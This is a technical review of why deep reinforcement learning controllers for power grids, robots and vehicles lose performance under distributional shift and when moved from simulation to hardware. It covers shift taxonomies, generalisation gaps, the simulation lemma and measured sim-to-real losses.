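# Distributional shift and generalisation failures of deep reinforcement learning in cyber-physical systems

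## What does it mean for a trained controller to meet conditions it was not trained on?

Deep reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts a neural network to make actions with good results more likely. Researchers have used it to train controllers for power grids, vehicles, buildings and robots. These are all cyber-physical systems, in which networked computers control a physical process through sensors and actuators. According to *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, both the computational and the physical parts define how such a system behaves. A controller can therefore start to fail without any change to its code when the physical part changes, for example when a sensor drifts, a motor wears or a power line goes out of service. Distributional shift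 is a change of this kind in the process that generates the controller's interaction with its environment.

### A grid whose operator can switch lines

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from generators to the places that consume it. It is a network in which substations are the nodes and lines are the connections. Current spreads over all available paths according to physical laws, so operators cannot direct power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. When one line drops out, its share of the current moves to the others and may overload them. Each line has a thermal limit, above which it can overheat, sag towards the ground or damage equipment. Operators therefore mainly monitor each line's loading, which is the power flowing through it divided by its limit, and a loading above 1 is an overload.

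An operator can relieve an overload by paying generators to produce more or less, which is expensive. The alternative is to change the topology, meaning which elements connect to which. The operator can disconnect or reconnect a line, or split a substation in two by moving some of its connections to a second busbar (the conductor to which lines, generators and loads attach). According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026), this is cheap because it needs only the remotely controlled circuit breakers that a modern grid already has, and these can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Han, Xu and Hill also stress that switching a line affects flows across the whole network, whereas a change in generation or load acts more locally. The drawback for a learned controller is that a distant line that somebody else has switched out can alter the effect of a familiar local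 action.

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE opened this problem to machine-learning researchers through a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, and it has since supplied a simulator, Grid2Op. The simulator advances in five-minute steps and by default allows one substation change and one line switch per step (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically and cannot be reconnected for some time. The run ends as soon as any load or generator is disconnected. Even the 36-substation grid of the 2020 competition offered about 65,000 possible actions. All results from these competitions come from simulation.

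Controllers are trained in simulators because trial and error on a real system is expensive, dangerous and slow. No grid operator would accept thousands of regional blackouts as part of training. A controller that acts every five minutes makes only 8,640 decisions in a 30-day month, and a simulator can run through that many in far less time. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) gives much the same reasons for robots, and adds that no simulator reproduces the world exactly, so a policy that does well in simulation may do worse outside it. Letting the controller continue to learn after installation does not remove this problem, because it must still perform tolerably well on its first day to be safe to install, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out.

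### The vocabulary

The *state*, s, is the full condition of the system at one moment. For the grid, this means the topology, the flow on every line, and all generation and consumption. The *observation*, o, is the information the controller receives, which for the grid is meter readings with their errors and gaps. When the observation does not fully reveal the state, the problem is *partially observable*, and a controller may do better by using past observations as well as the latest one. The *action*, a, is what the controller does, such as reconnecting line 12. The *reward*, r, is the score for a single step, such as a penalty for overloads and for money paid to generators.

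A *policy*, π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, or more generally into probabilities of actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers. Training searches for the θ with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour after the next reward has about 89% of its weight, and a reward one day after it has about 6%.

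Two older types of controller serve as baselines for learned policies. A rule-based controller follows instructions that an engineer wrote in advance, such as "reconnect a line whenever it becomes disconnected", a rule that most competition entries since 2020 have included. Model predictive control uses a model of the system to make a short forecast, chooses an action by optimising over that forecast, and repeats the calculation at the next step. Both types are serious alternatives to learned policies. Van der Sar and colleagues report that in the 2022 competition, the second-placed team relied on brute-force search and optimisation after its learned agents had failed to do better, and the third-placed entry used no learning.

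### Five places where a shift can enter

"Conditions it was not trained on" is still a loose phrase. A new load pattern, a faulty meter and a missing line are all unfamiliar conditions, but they act on the controller by different routes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the routes by writing down the joint probability of everything that happens in one step of interaction, where s′ is the next state:

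p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula follows the order of events: the system is in a state, the sensors produce an observation, the policy selects an action, the system moves to a new state, and a reward results. It assumes that once the state and action are fixed, the observation affects neither the next state nor the reward. This is reasonable for a grid, since meter readings affect the flow of electricity only through the controller's actions.

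Each factor comes from its own mechanism, and a distributional shift requires at least one of the five mechanisms to change.

| Mechanism | Factor | Example in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s₀) | Training runs start at moderate load; real operation starts on a winter evening near the peak |
| Observation | p(o\|s) | A meter reads 5% low, so a line at 102% of its limit appears to be at 97% |
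| Policy implementation | p(a\|s,o) | The control computer runs the network at lower numerical precision than the training computer |
| Transition dynamics | p(s′\|s,a) | A line goes out, and the same switching action now sends power elsewhere |
| Reward | p(r\|s,a,s′) | A new tariff doubles the cost of asking a generator to change its output |

The first factor acts only at the start of an episode (one complete run), because every later state results from the step before it. If the grid drifts into unusual states later in the episode, such as at noon, the cause is one of the other factors or the policy.

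Running a trained network at lower precision can change the controller's action, though it may often be harmless. Suppose the network assigns values of 2.31 and 2.34 to two actions, and the control computer rounds to the nearest tenth. Both values become 2.3, so which line is switched now depends on an arbitrary tie-break, even though the learned parameters θ have not changed.

Once training has ended, a policy normally does not receive the reward as an input, so a new tariff does not change its behaviour. The return falls because the policy still balances line switching against generator payments according to the old tariff.

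Outages need the most care to classify because the answer depends on what the simulator already contained. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move by one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The obstacles' movement is not a shift, but a change in the rule would be. By the same reasoning, a sudden line outage is a change in the transition dynamics for a policy whose simulator never dropped a line, but not for one whose simulator dropped lines at realistic rates. A line that is already out when the episode begins may instead count as a change in the initial state, because Wibowo and colleagues assign any layout fixed at the start to p(s₀). They also treat noise added to an action after the policy has issued it as a change in the dynamics, which suggests that a circuit breaker that responds late belongs in the same category.

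A shift can also be invisible in the data that reach the controller. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case with a mirrored camera, which is easy to adapt to the grid. Suppose the northern area is the more heavily loaded one at the start of 70% of episodes, and the meters report this correctly. Later the figure falls to 30%, and in the same week a technician swaps the two meter feeds. The controller still reads "north heavier" in 70% of episodes, but that reading is now always wrong. The observation statistics alone cannot reveal the change, although the controller's own actions may, once relief sent north fails to lower the northern reading.

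Wibowo and colleagues tested all five shifts in a simulated 30-by-30 grid where an agent searches for a target. They trained three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 250 episodes, altered one mechanism, and let learning continue for another 150. When the obstacles began to move, DQN returned close to its earlier success rate, while for PPO this was the most harmful of the five changes. Displacing the observation by one cell caused sharp drops in DQN and A2C but only a small one in PPO. Five runs per condition in such a simple environment are weak evidence for choosing an algorithm for a power grid, but they are enough to show that a claim of robustness to distributional shift is incomplete unless it names the mechanism. The experimental studies that Wibowo and colleagues chose to map against their classification each covered only some of the mechanisms, and none tested an observation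 shift or an implementation shift.

### When the change happens

The same change can occur between training and deployment or during operation. An engineer may train a policy on a model of last year's grid and install it on this year's, which has one line fewer, so the policy faces the difference from the start. Or the policy may run for months on the grid it was trained for until a storm takes the line down. The research literature usually discusses the first case as *out-of-distribution generalisation* and the second as *non-stationarity*, often as if they were separate problems. Wibowo and colleagues treat them as two possible timings of a change, either of which can combine with any of the five categories of what changes. Both cases can also occur together, as they will for most controllers that leave a simulator and then stay in service for years.

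When a line is missing from the start, the controller has no earlier experience of the real grid to compare with. If the grid changes during operation, the controller has a record of how it used to respond. A monitoring program, or the policy itself if it has some memory, can then compare new responses with earlier ones. The shift adaptation score that Wibowo and colleagues propose builds on this before-and-after comparison.

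### Why learning does not count as a shift

The policy changes throughout training, and so do the data it generates. An untrained network may cut off a town within the first hour, while a later version keeps the grid running for weeks and so visits very different states. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a distributional shift, because they compare the two situations for the same policy parameters θ, and the grid, the meters, the control computer and the reward all work as they did before. This restriction is useful because if updates to θ counted, every successful training run would be a shift, and the term would no longer single out cases in which something outside the learning process had changed.

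The term "distributional shift" has another sense, mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot try anything out. Suppose the log covers ten years of human operators who almost never split a certain substation. The learning algorithm may badly overrate that action because the log contains few records to correct the estimate, and the finished policy may then choose it often. Offline researchers call this mismatch between the log and the policy's behaviour a distributional shift. This report treats it as a problem of data coverage, because the grid has not changed. Poor coverage and a changed grid may look alike to the operator, since the policy acts badly in unfamiliar conditions in both cases, but they need different remedies. A more varied log helps with poor coverage, but it does not help if the grid has changed since the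 log was recorded.

### Families of environments and the generalisation gap

Measuring a loss in performance requires specifying which conditions belong to training and which to testing. Kirk and colleagues do this with the *contextual Markov decision process*, a family of environments, each labelled by a *context* c. For the grid, c might include the level of demand, the capacity of each line and the error of each meter. The context can influence the starting state, the observations, the dynamics and the reward. A policy is trained on one set of contexts, C_train, and tested on another, C_test. Moving from simulator to reality is a special case in which C_train describes simulated grids and C_test describes the real one. The policy may or may not be able to observe c, and for a real grid c is not given.

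The formalism has two restrictions that matter for physical systems. First, the context stays fixed within an episode, so the formalism suits differences between training and deployment better than changes during an episode. If a power line fails partway through, the failure has to be treated as part of the state or as the start of a new episode. Second, every member of the family has the same set of actions. A grid that gains a substation gains new switching actions and no longer fits. This is one reason graph neural networks are attractive, since their input need not have a fixed size.

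Kirk and colleagues study *zero-shot* use, in which the policy gets no further training in the test contexts, though it may have a memory and adjust its behaviour within a single episode. The difficulty of the test depends on where C_test lies relative to C_train. Suppose the training runs include high demand with full line capacity, and low demand with capacity reduced by hot weather. A test at full capacity, with demand between two levels that occurred in training, is interpolation. A test with demand 20% above the highest training level is extrapolation. A warm evening with fairly high demand and somewhat reduced capacity falls between these cases, because each value occurred in training but the two never occurred together. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. It is easy to overlook because each quantity, checked on its own, is within its training range.

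The *generalisation gap* is the policy's average return over the training contexts minus its average return over the test contexts:

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

With invented returns for two grid policies:

Policy A: 900 − 600 = 300  
Policy B: 500 − 480 = 20

Policy B has by far the smaller gap but is the worse controller under the test conditions, with a return of 480 against 600. A policy that acts at random would probably have a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies first by their test return, and using the gap as a supplement when users need assurance that performance in service will stay close to performance in training.

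A policy can also do worse in testing than in training when the distribution has not shifted. In Procgen, a set of video games that Kirk and colleagues use as their standard example, a policy trains on 200 levels and then plays levels drawn at random from the same generator. A policy that has memorised its 200 levels will do worse on the new ones. A grid policy trained on 200 recorded days can fail in the same way on day 201. To measure how much of a loss a missing power line has caused, an experimenter needs to test the policy on new days with the line in place and on the same days without it.

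The generalisation gap, training return minus test return, is also meaningful only if the two returns are comparable. They are not comparable after a tariff change, because the same behaviour earns a different score. A gap of zero is weak evidence of generalisation if the test conditions are easier than the training conditions. A policy trained on winter peaks and tested in a mild spring may even have a negative gap because the power lines carry less load.

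## Why does a policy that works in simulation fail when conditions change?

The generalisation gap measures the size of a performance loss but doesn't identify its cause. Several causes involve neural networks and the way engineers train them, but a more basic one occurs even in a controller with a single adjustable number.

### A controller with one adjustable number

This example is the author's own illustration, not a published experiment. A quantity x ought to be zero, for instance the difference between a room's temperature and its setpoint. At every step a controller measures x and applies a correction u:

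x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t), with u(t) = −k x(t)

Here b is the strength of the actuator, and the gain k is the policy's only parameter. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(t+1) = (1 − bk) x(t), so every step multiplies the error by 1 − bk.

Suppose the simulator has b = 1, no noise and no delay, and the reward at each step is −x². Training then arrives at k = 1, the only gain that removes the whole error in one step. With k = 0.5, the error halves at each step and takes seven steps to fall below 1% of its starting value.

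The controller can become unstable if the real actuator is stronger than the simulated one. With an actuator strength of b = 1.5, the gain k = 1 multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step, so the controller overshoots but still settles. With b = 2.2, the factor is −1.2, so each correction overshoots by more than the last, and an error of 0.01 grows past 1 within 26 steps.

A delayed measurement causes a different kind of harm. Suppose b is 1 again, but the controller acts on the previous reading, so that u(t) = −k x(t−1). If the error has been 1 for two steps, k = 1 makes it repeat the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. With k = 0.5, the sequence is 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0, and the oscillations die away.

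The final case has no delay but adds an independent measurement error n of variance v at every step. The next error is (1 − k)x − kn, so the steady variance P satisfies P = (1 − k)²P + k²v, which gives P = vk/(2 − k). This is v/3 for k = 0.5 and v for k = 1, so the higher gain passes all of the measurement noise on to the plant.

| Condition | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: b = 1 | Error gone in one step | Error halves each step |
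| b = 1.5 | Error × −0.5 | Error × 0.25 |
| b = 2.2 | Error × −1.2, diverges | Error × −0.1 |
| b = 1, one-step delay | Oscillates without settling | Settles |
| b = 1, noise of variance v | Steady variance v | Steady variance v/3 |
| b = 2.2 and one-step delay | Diverges | Diverges slowly |

The cautious gain works under more changes, but training does not select it because it is slower in the training conditions. It can handle the strong actuator or the delay alone, but not both together, and it would also be the slower of the two gains if the real actuator were weaker than the simulated one. The optimiser used up the safety margin because the training return did not reward keeping one. Nothing in the example depends on a neural network, a shortage of data or a faulty simulator.

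### Faults in the simulator that raise the return

The simulator above modelled its conditions exactly. Most simulators are only approximate, and training reinforces behaviour that earns a high return, whether that return comes from accurate physics or a fault in the program. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy can therefore do very well in simulation purely by exploiting modelling errors.

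*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) tested nine navigation policies both in a simulator called Habitat and on a real robot. In Habitat, an agent that touched a wall slid along it, and the trained policies came to rely on this. The real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact, so policies that relied on sliding failed badly there. Across the nine policies, the rank correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order in both. Simulation results predicted the robot's results better after the researchers turned sliding off.

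Sliding favoured one kind of behaviour. But errors that favour no policy in particular also lead to disappointment, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show. They treat the unknown physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, as random, and estimate a policy's return by averaging over n sampled versions of the simulator. For any policy fixed in advance, this estimate Ĵₙ(θ) is correct on average. Training, however, picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is likely to be one that the sampled errors happened to flatter. In symbols:

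E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ)] ≥ 0

Both maxima are taken over the policy parameters θ, and J is the return in one version of the system. Muratore and colleagues call the difference the *simulation optimisation bias*. For example, suppose two policies both have a true return of 100, and the simulator independently rates each at 110 or 90 with equal probability. At least one gets 110 in three cases out of four, so the higher rating averages 105. With ten such policies, the highest rating averages 109.98. A neural network can represent far more than ten policies, although their errors are not independent.

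Muratore and colleagues also prove that the bias cannot increase as n grows, which is one argument for randomised training. The proof assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the sampled simulators, so it does not apply when all the simulators share a fault, such as frictionless walls.

The fault can be worse when the simulator is itself a neural network, trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal D inside several such networks, then tested them in a conventional physics simulator but not on a real robot. Policies from three networks that Singh had rebuilt earned higher returns in training than a policy from the originally released network (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 against 2.07). In the physics simulator, these three policies fell in every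 episode, while the policy from the released network fell in 10% of episodes. The recording used to train the rebuilt networks contained no falls, so they almost never predicted one. Training then led the failed policies into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original developers' policy. Singh's rebuilt networks learned from about 8,000 transitions, against the six million that the developers report, so the failure rates are weak evidence about larger learned simulators. The way the policies failed is better evidence, because any recording of faultless operation lacks examples of failure.

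Sometimes a policy fails because its reward is flawed. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated assembly task whose success test accepts a part pushed in to the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture. Improving the physics elsewhere in the simulator does not fix such a test.

### Few scenarios, learned by heart

Even a flawless simulator exposes a policy only to the situations engineers put into it. A power grid policy can memorise the recorded days it trains on, because the meter readings at six in the morning differ slightly each day and so identify the day. A large enough neural network can link each morning's readings to the switching actions that happened to suit that day's evening peak, without learning any general rule about line loading.

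Training can make a policy worse in conditions it has not seen. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained PPO on only 50 levels of a maze game from Procgen. The return on unseen levels fell as training went on, and the finished policy did worse on them than the random policy it had started from.

Researchers were slow to notice the problem because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, much of the field tested policies in the same environment used for training. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) was among the early studies to separate training and test conditions, using simulated walking, hopping, running and balancing tasks. On the walking task, training return and performance under changed conditions rose together at first, but performance under changed conditions then declined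 as training continued. Across seven variants of PPO, training return correlated negatively with robustness in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance. These results are mainly of historical interest because the algorithms are old and the simulated bodies simple.

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) again found with simulated robots that PPO did well in a few training environments and much worse in test environments with different dynamics. They then adjusted the training reward, using only the total score that the resulting policies earned in a separate group of environments. With that reward, test performance was about as high as training performance. At least part of the original loss therefore came from what the policy had learned, rather than from the test environments being harder.

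### Inputs outside the training range

A neural network returns an answer even for inputs unlike any in its training data. The form of that answer depends largely on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted inputs. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU network computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at their edges. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), the network's output quickly becomes a straight line along any direction from the origin outside the training range. The formal proof covers two-layer networks. Such a network can match a target function outside that range only if the target is nearly linear there.

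Much of the physics in a power grid is nonlinear. For example, heating in a conductor grows with the square of the current. Suppose a neural network has learned this relation perfectly up to the rated current, but extrapolates beyond it in a straight line with the slope at that point. At 1.5 times the rated current, it predicts 2.0 times the rated heating instead of 2.25. At twice the rated current, it predicts 3 times instead of 4. The network therefore underestimates heating most in severe overloads, where mistakes do the most damage.

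Other activation functions fail in other ways. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that networks built from tanh units, which level off at both ends, tend towards a constant output. A tanh controller would therefore respond to a very large disturbance with about the same action as to a moderately large one. For newer functions, the shape of a single unit can be a poor guide to how the whole network behaves. A GELU unit levels off on one side and rises on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network that diverged on both sides.

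The network's output also doesn't indicate when an input is far from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* cites a proof that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident on such inputs. These findings come from prediction tasks, but a policy network has the same building blocks, and there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't apply to it. They do not explain every failure, though. When a power grid loses a line, every reading may stay within its familiar range even though the right response has changed.

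### Actions that change the next input

A controller's mistake changes the states it meets next, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. If a grid policy switches a line as though a parallel line were in service, but the parallel line is out, loading rises elsewhere. The policy then has to act in a state that was rare in training, where its choices are less reliable, and a further mistake may trip another line. Similarly, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes how differences in sensing and motor behaviour bring a robot hand into states where the learned policy is no longer accurate, and the errors compound.

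Feedback corrects many modelling errors, which is the main reason engineers use it. In the one-number controller with k = 1 and b = 1.5, the model is wrong by half, yet feedback still halves the error at every step. The claim in *Physical AI* that closed-loop operation amplifies any kind of gap is therefore too strong. Errors compound when changed conditions make the correction itself a source of error, as at b = 2.2, or when the policy reaches states from which it has not learned to recover.

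### The simulation lemma

A standard theorem, the *simulation lemma*, limits how much damage this can do. Take two systems with the same states and actions, such as a simulator and the real plant, and run the same policy in both. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward in any state. Let ε_T be the largest difference between the two systems' next-state distributions, which one gets by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all next states. A simulator that sends 1% of the probability to wrong states has ε_T = 0.02, because that 1% is missing in one place and surplus in another. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original result with its exact constants:

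|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

V and V̂ are the policy's expected returns in the two systems from the same starting state. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The factor in front of ε_R is also 100, and the factor in front of ε_T is 0.99/0.0002 = 4,950. A reward error of 0.01 can therefore change the return by at most 1, and a transition error of 0.01 can change it by at most 49.5, about half of the maximum. The ε_T factor contains the square of 1 − γ because a wrong transition can happen at any of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that contribute substantially to the return, and each one can affect the rewards of roughly as many steps after it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that errors in the reward model matter less than errors in the dynamics.

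Once ε_T exceeds about 0.02, the bound is above 100 and excludes nothing. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share ε_T/2 of the whole probability at every step, as if none had gone astray before. At ε_T = 0.05 the running total reaches 100% after 40 steps and keeps growing. They follow the overlap between the two state distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so after 40 steps at least 36% is left. The improved bound is

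|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With γ = 0.99 and no reward error, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Transition error ε_T | Probability misplaced per step | Original bound | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 247.5 | 71.2 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound holds for all systems. In the first system, the agent stays in one state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the second, each step has probability ε_T/2 of moving the agent to a state with no reward and no exit. A robot's fall or a blackout is similar to that state. Where a system can recover from its errors, the actual loss will usually be far below the bound. The lemma compares the same policy in two systems. The bound doubles for the shortfall, on the real plant, of a policy optimised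 in the simulator relative to the best policy for that plant.

The bound is also loose for physical systems because ε_T ignores how far apart two states are. In the noiseless plant x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t), changing b from 1 to 1.01 barely changes the next state. But the two predictions differ whenever u is nonzero, so they share no probability and ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. Even the improved bound then permits a loss of 99 out of 100, though the change would hardly affect a controller with k = 0.5. Lobel and Parr cite other work that bounds multi-step error for dynamics that vary smoothly with the state, which suits such plants better.

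The lemma also requires ε_T to hold in every state, but nobody measures a simulator's error in every state. In one experiment, Singh briefly retrained the released network on data from the physics simulator and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted recordings of normal walking better than the released network, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh does not claim to know why, and the 18 copies are too closely related to settle the question. One plausible explanation is that the policies moved away from normal walking during training, into states where the measured accuracy did not apply.

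A second version of the lemma in the *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* allows for this by combining the model's error on the collected data with a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result as a sign that tighter analysis can add little, and that further progress has to come from training simulators towards a different objective.

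### When ordinary training aims at the wrong target

Ghosh and colleagues argue that ordinary training on a limited number of environments optimises for the wrong policy, even with a good simulator and a well-chosen network. They argue that this happens even if the new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones and every measurement is exact.

In one thought experiment, a robot must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that unambiguously shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so map reading earns the higher return and ordinary training selects it. In a new zoo the robot makes mistakes reading the map. If it is right less than 95% of the time, it would have done better to look through the windows,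 even though that strategy earned a lower return in every training zoo.

The second example is an experiment with pictures of clothing. The policy has to name the item, loses one point for each wrong guess and may keep guessing until it is right. Ordinary training with DQN produced a policy that always makes the same guess for the same picture, so when the first guess is wrong it repeats the mistake indefinitely. Suppose label A has an 80% probability of being correct and label B has 20%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, guessing A forever loses an expected 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, while trying A and then B loses an expected 0.2 points.

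The general argument runs as follows. The training data D are compatible with many possible environments M, which agree about the training cases and differ elsewhere. In use, the policy meets one of them without being told which. Its expected test return is therefore an average over all of them, weighted by their probability given the data:

J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The identity of the environment is a hidden part of the state, so even a fully observed problem becomes partially observable. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process), where the hidden part is what the training data left undetermined. The best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment it is in. Without memory, the best policy generally randomises its choices. In the clothing example, it would guess A two-thirds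 of the time and B one-third, in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities.

The one-number controller, also an illustration made for this report, behaves in the same way. Let b be either 1 or 2.2 with equal probability, and let x be measured exactly. After one action, a controller with memory can calculate b as (x(1) − x(0))/u(0) and remove the remaining error at the second step, so its first action only has to keep the error small in both cases. The average of (1 − k)² and (1 − 2.2k)² is lowest at k ≈ 0.55, although the ideal gain is k = 1 for b = 1 and k ≈ 0.45 for b = 2.2. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that the best action under uncertainty can be one that is not the best in any of the possible environments. Training with b = 1 alone does not reward a policy for learning either the compromise or the correction that follows it.

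Adding randomness to a policy, as many training algorithms do, is not a reliable substitute. The right amount depends on how uncertain the situation is, and Ghosh and colleagues show that a general-purpose rule can do arbitrarily badly. Their method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each one for departing from a combined policy. It achieved a higher test return than PPO in three of four Procgen games and the same return in the fourth. They describe the method as a crude approximation, and video games are very different from power grids. The theory also assumes that the environments under consideration include the real one, with a sensible probability. That assumption is doubtful for a controller trained in a simulator, because the average over environments leaves out any delay that no version of the simulator contains.

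## How much performance is lost on real hardware?

The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the loss, but measuring the actual loss requires a test on hardware. A useful test runs the same policy in the simulator and on the physical system, without further training, and scores both runs the same way. Few studies publish both scores, and those that do mostly come from laboratories and research facilities.

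### Three model cars on a laboratory road

*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested driving policies on a laboratory testbed. The policies came from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several controllers learn in a shared environment. The 1:18-scale cars are 22 cm long and drive on an indoor map with an eight-lane intersection, a highway loop and connecting ramps. A ceiling camera locates them. Every car uses the same policy, a small neural network that turns 32 inputs, such as the distances to the lane edges, into a speed and a steering angle. The policies were trained in simulation with four cars, and only on the intersection.

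The team then ran the policies on the whole map with three cars, in three environments. The first is the training simulator, which carries out every command immediately and without noise. The second is a digital twin, a simulator fitted to one particular physical system, in this case using recordings of the real cars. It simulates imperfect sensors and motors. The third is the physical lab. In each environment, three separately trained policies were each run three times from each of three sets of starting positions, giving 27 runs of 18 seconds.

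| Measure | Training simulator | Digital twin | Physical lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m, mean ± standard deviation | 0.37 ± 1.33 | 2.10 ± 2.80 | 4.49 ± 6.26 |
| The same, interquartile mean | 0.47 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Metres driven outside the lane per 100 m | 45.99 ± 6.69 | 38.80 ± 9.57 | 41.09 ± 7.21 |
| Distance from the lane's centre (m) | 0.050 ± 0.009 | 0.041 ± 0.010 | 0.044 ± 0.010 |
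| Speed (m/s) | 0.759 ± 0.024 | 0.771 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.035 |

Collisions were about twelve times as frequent in the lab as in the training simulator, but that ratio does not isolate the sim-to-real gap, because the control chain also changed. In the training simulator, the policy's commands go straight to the car. In the twin and the lab, software first turns a series of commands into a planned path, and a model predictive controller then steers the car along it. The step from simulator to twin also changes the vehicle model, the noise and the delays, and the results do not separate the effects of these four changes. Only the step from twin to lab keeps the control chain the same, and across that step the mean collision rate roughly doubled, from 2.10 to 4.49.

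Even the doubling from twin to lab is uncertain. Three cars at these speeds cover about 40 m between them in 18 seconds, so a single collision adds about 2.5 collisions per 100 m to a run's rate. The averages therefore correspond to roughly 4 collisions in the simulator, 24 in the twin and 48 in the lab, each over 27 runs. The lab's standard deviation is larger than its mean, which suggests that a few bad runs account for much of the total. The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs, is less sensitive to these and rises from 1.47 in the twin to 2.45 in the lab. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the twin and lab means would extend from about −0.2 to 5 collisions per 100 m, but they are not fully independent because they share three policies and three sets of starting positions. Chance could account for the increase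 from twin to lab. It is unlikely to explain the whole increase from simulator to lab, but that increase is harder to interpret because it has several causes.

The simulator's interquartile mean of 0.47 is probably an error. With about 4 collisions in 27 runs, at least 23 runs had none, so the middle half should average zero.

The policies did worse on collisions on hardware than in simulation, but slightly better at lane keeping. The cars drove 41 of every 100 metres outside their lane in the lab, compared with 46 in the simulator. Beerwerth and colleagues attribute this improvement to the model predictive controller, which smooths the policy's abrupt commands. Both figures are poor, possibly in part because the policies had trained only on the intersection. Any loss from this limited training would already be present in simulation. The study did not measure that loss separately, although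 the team cites its own earlier work as evidence that it is small.

The team limited the evaluation to three cars because, in preliminary trials with more cars, for instance five, the physical cars collided often and people had to step in repeatedly. The rate of 4.49 therefore describes light traffic that the policies could handle. It also does not apply to full-size vehicles, because the model cars drive at less than 2 m/s and differ from real ones in their inertia, friction and delays.

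### Tuning an electron beam

For *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to adjust five magnets at ARES, a research accelerator in Hamburg, until the electron beam has a chosen position and size on a screen. They trained it entirely in a simulator that randomly varied the incoming beam and the alignment of the magnets. The median error was 4 µm in 300 simulated trials and 24.46 µm in 22 trials on the accelerator.

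The measured error was six times as large on the real accelerator as in simulation, but the real screen is accurate only to about 20 µm. Even a perfectly tuned beam could appear to be that far off, so the true loss may be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 µm. The policy was also allowed fewer steps on the accelerator than in simulation, because machine time was scarce. Kaiser and colleagues think the policy may also have slightly overfitted to the simulator.

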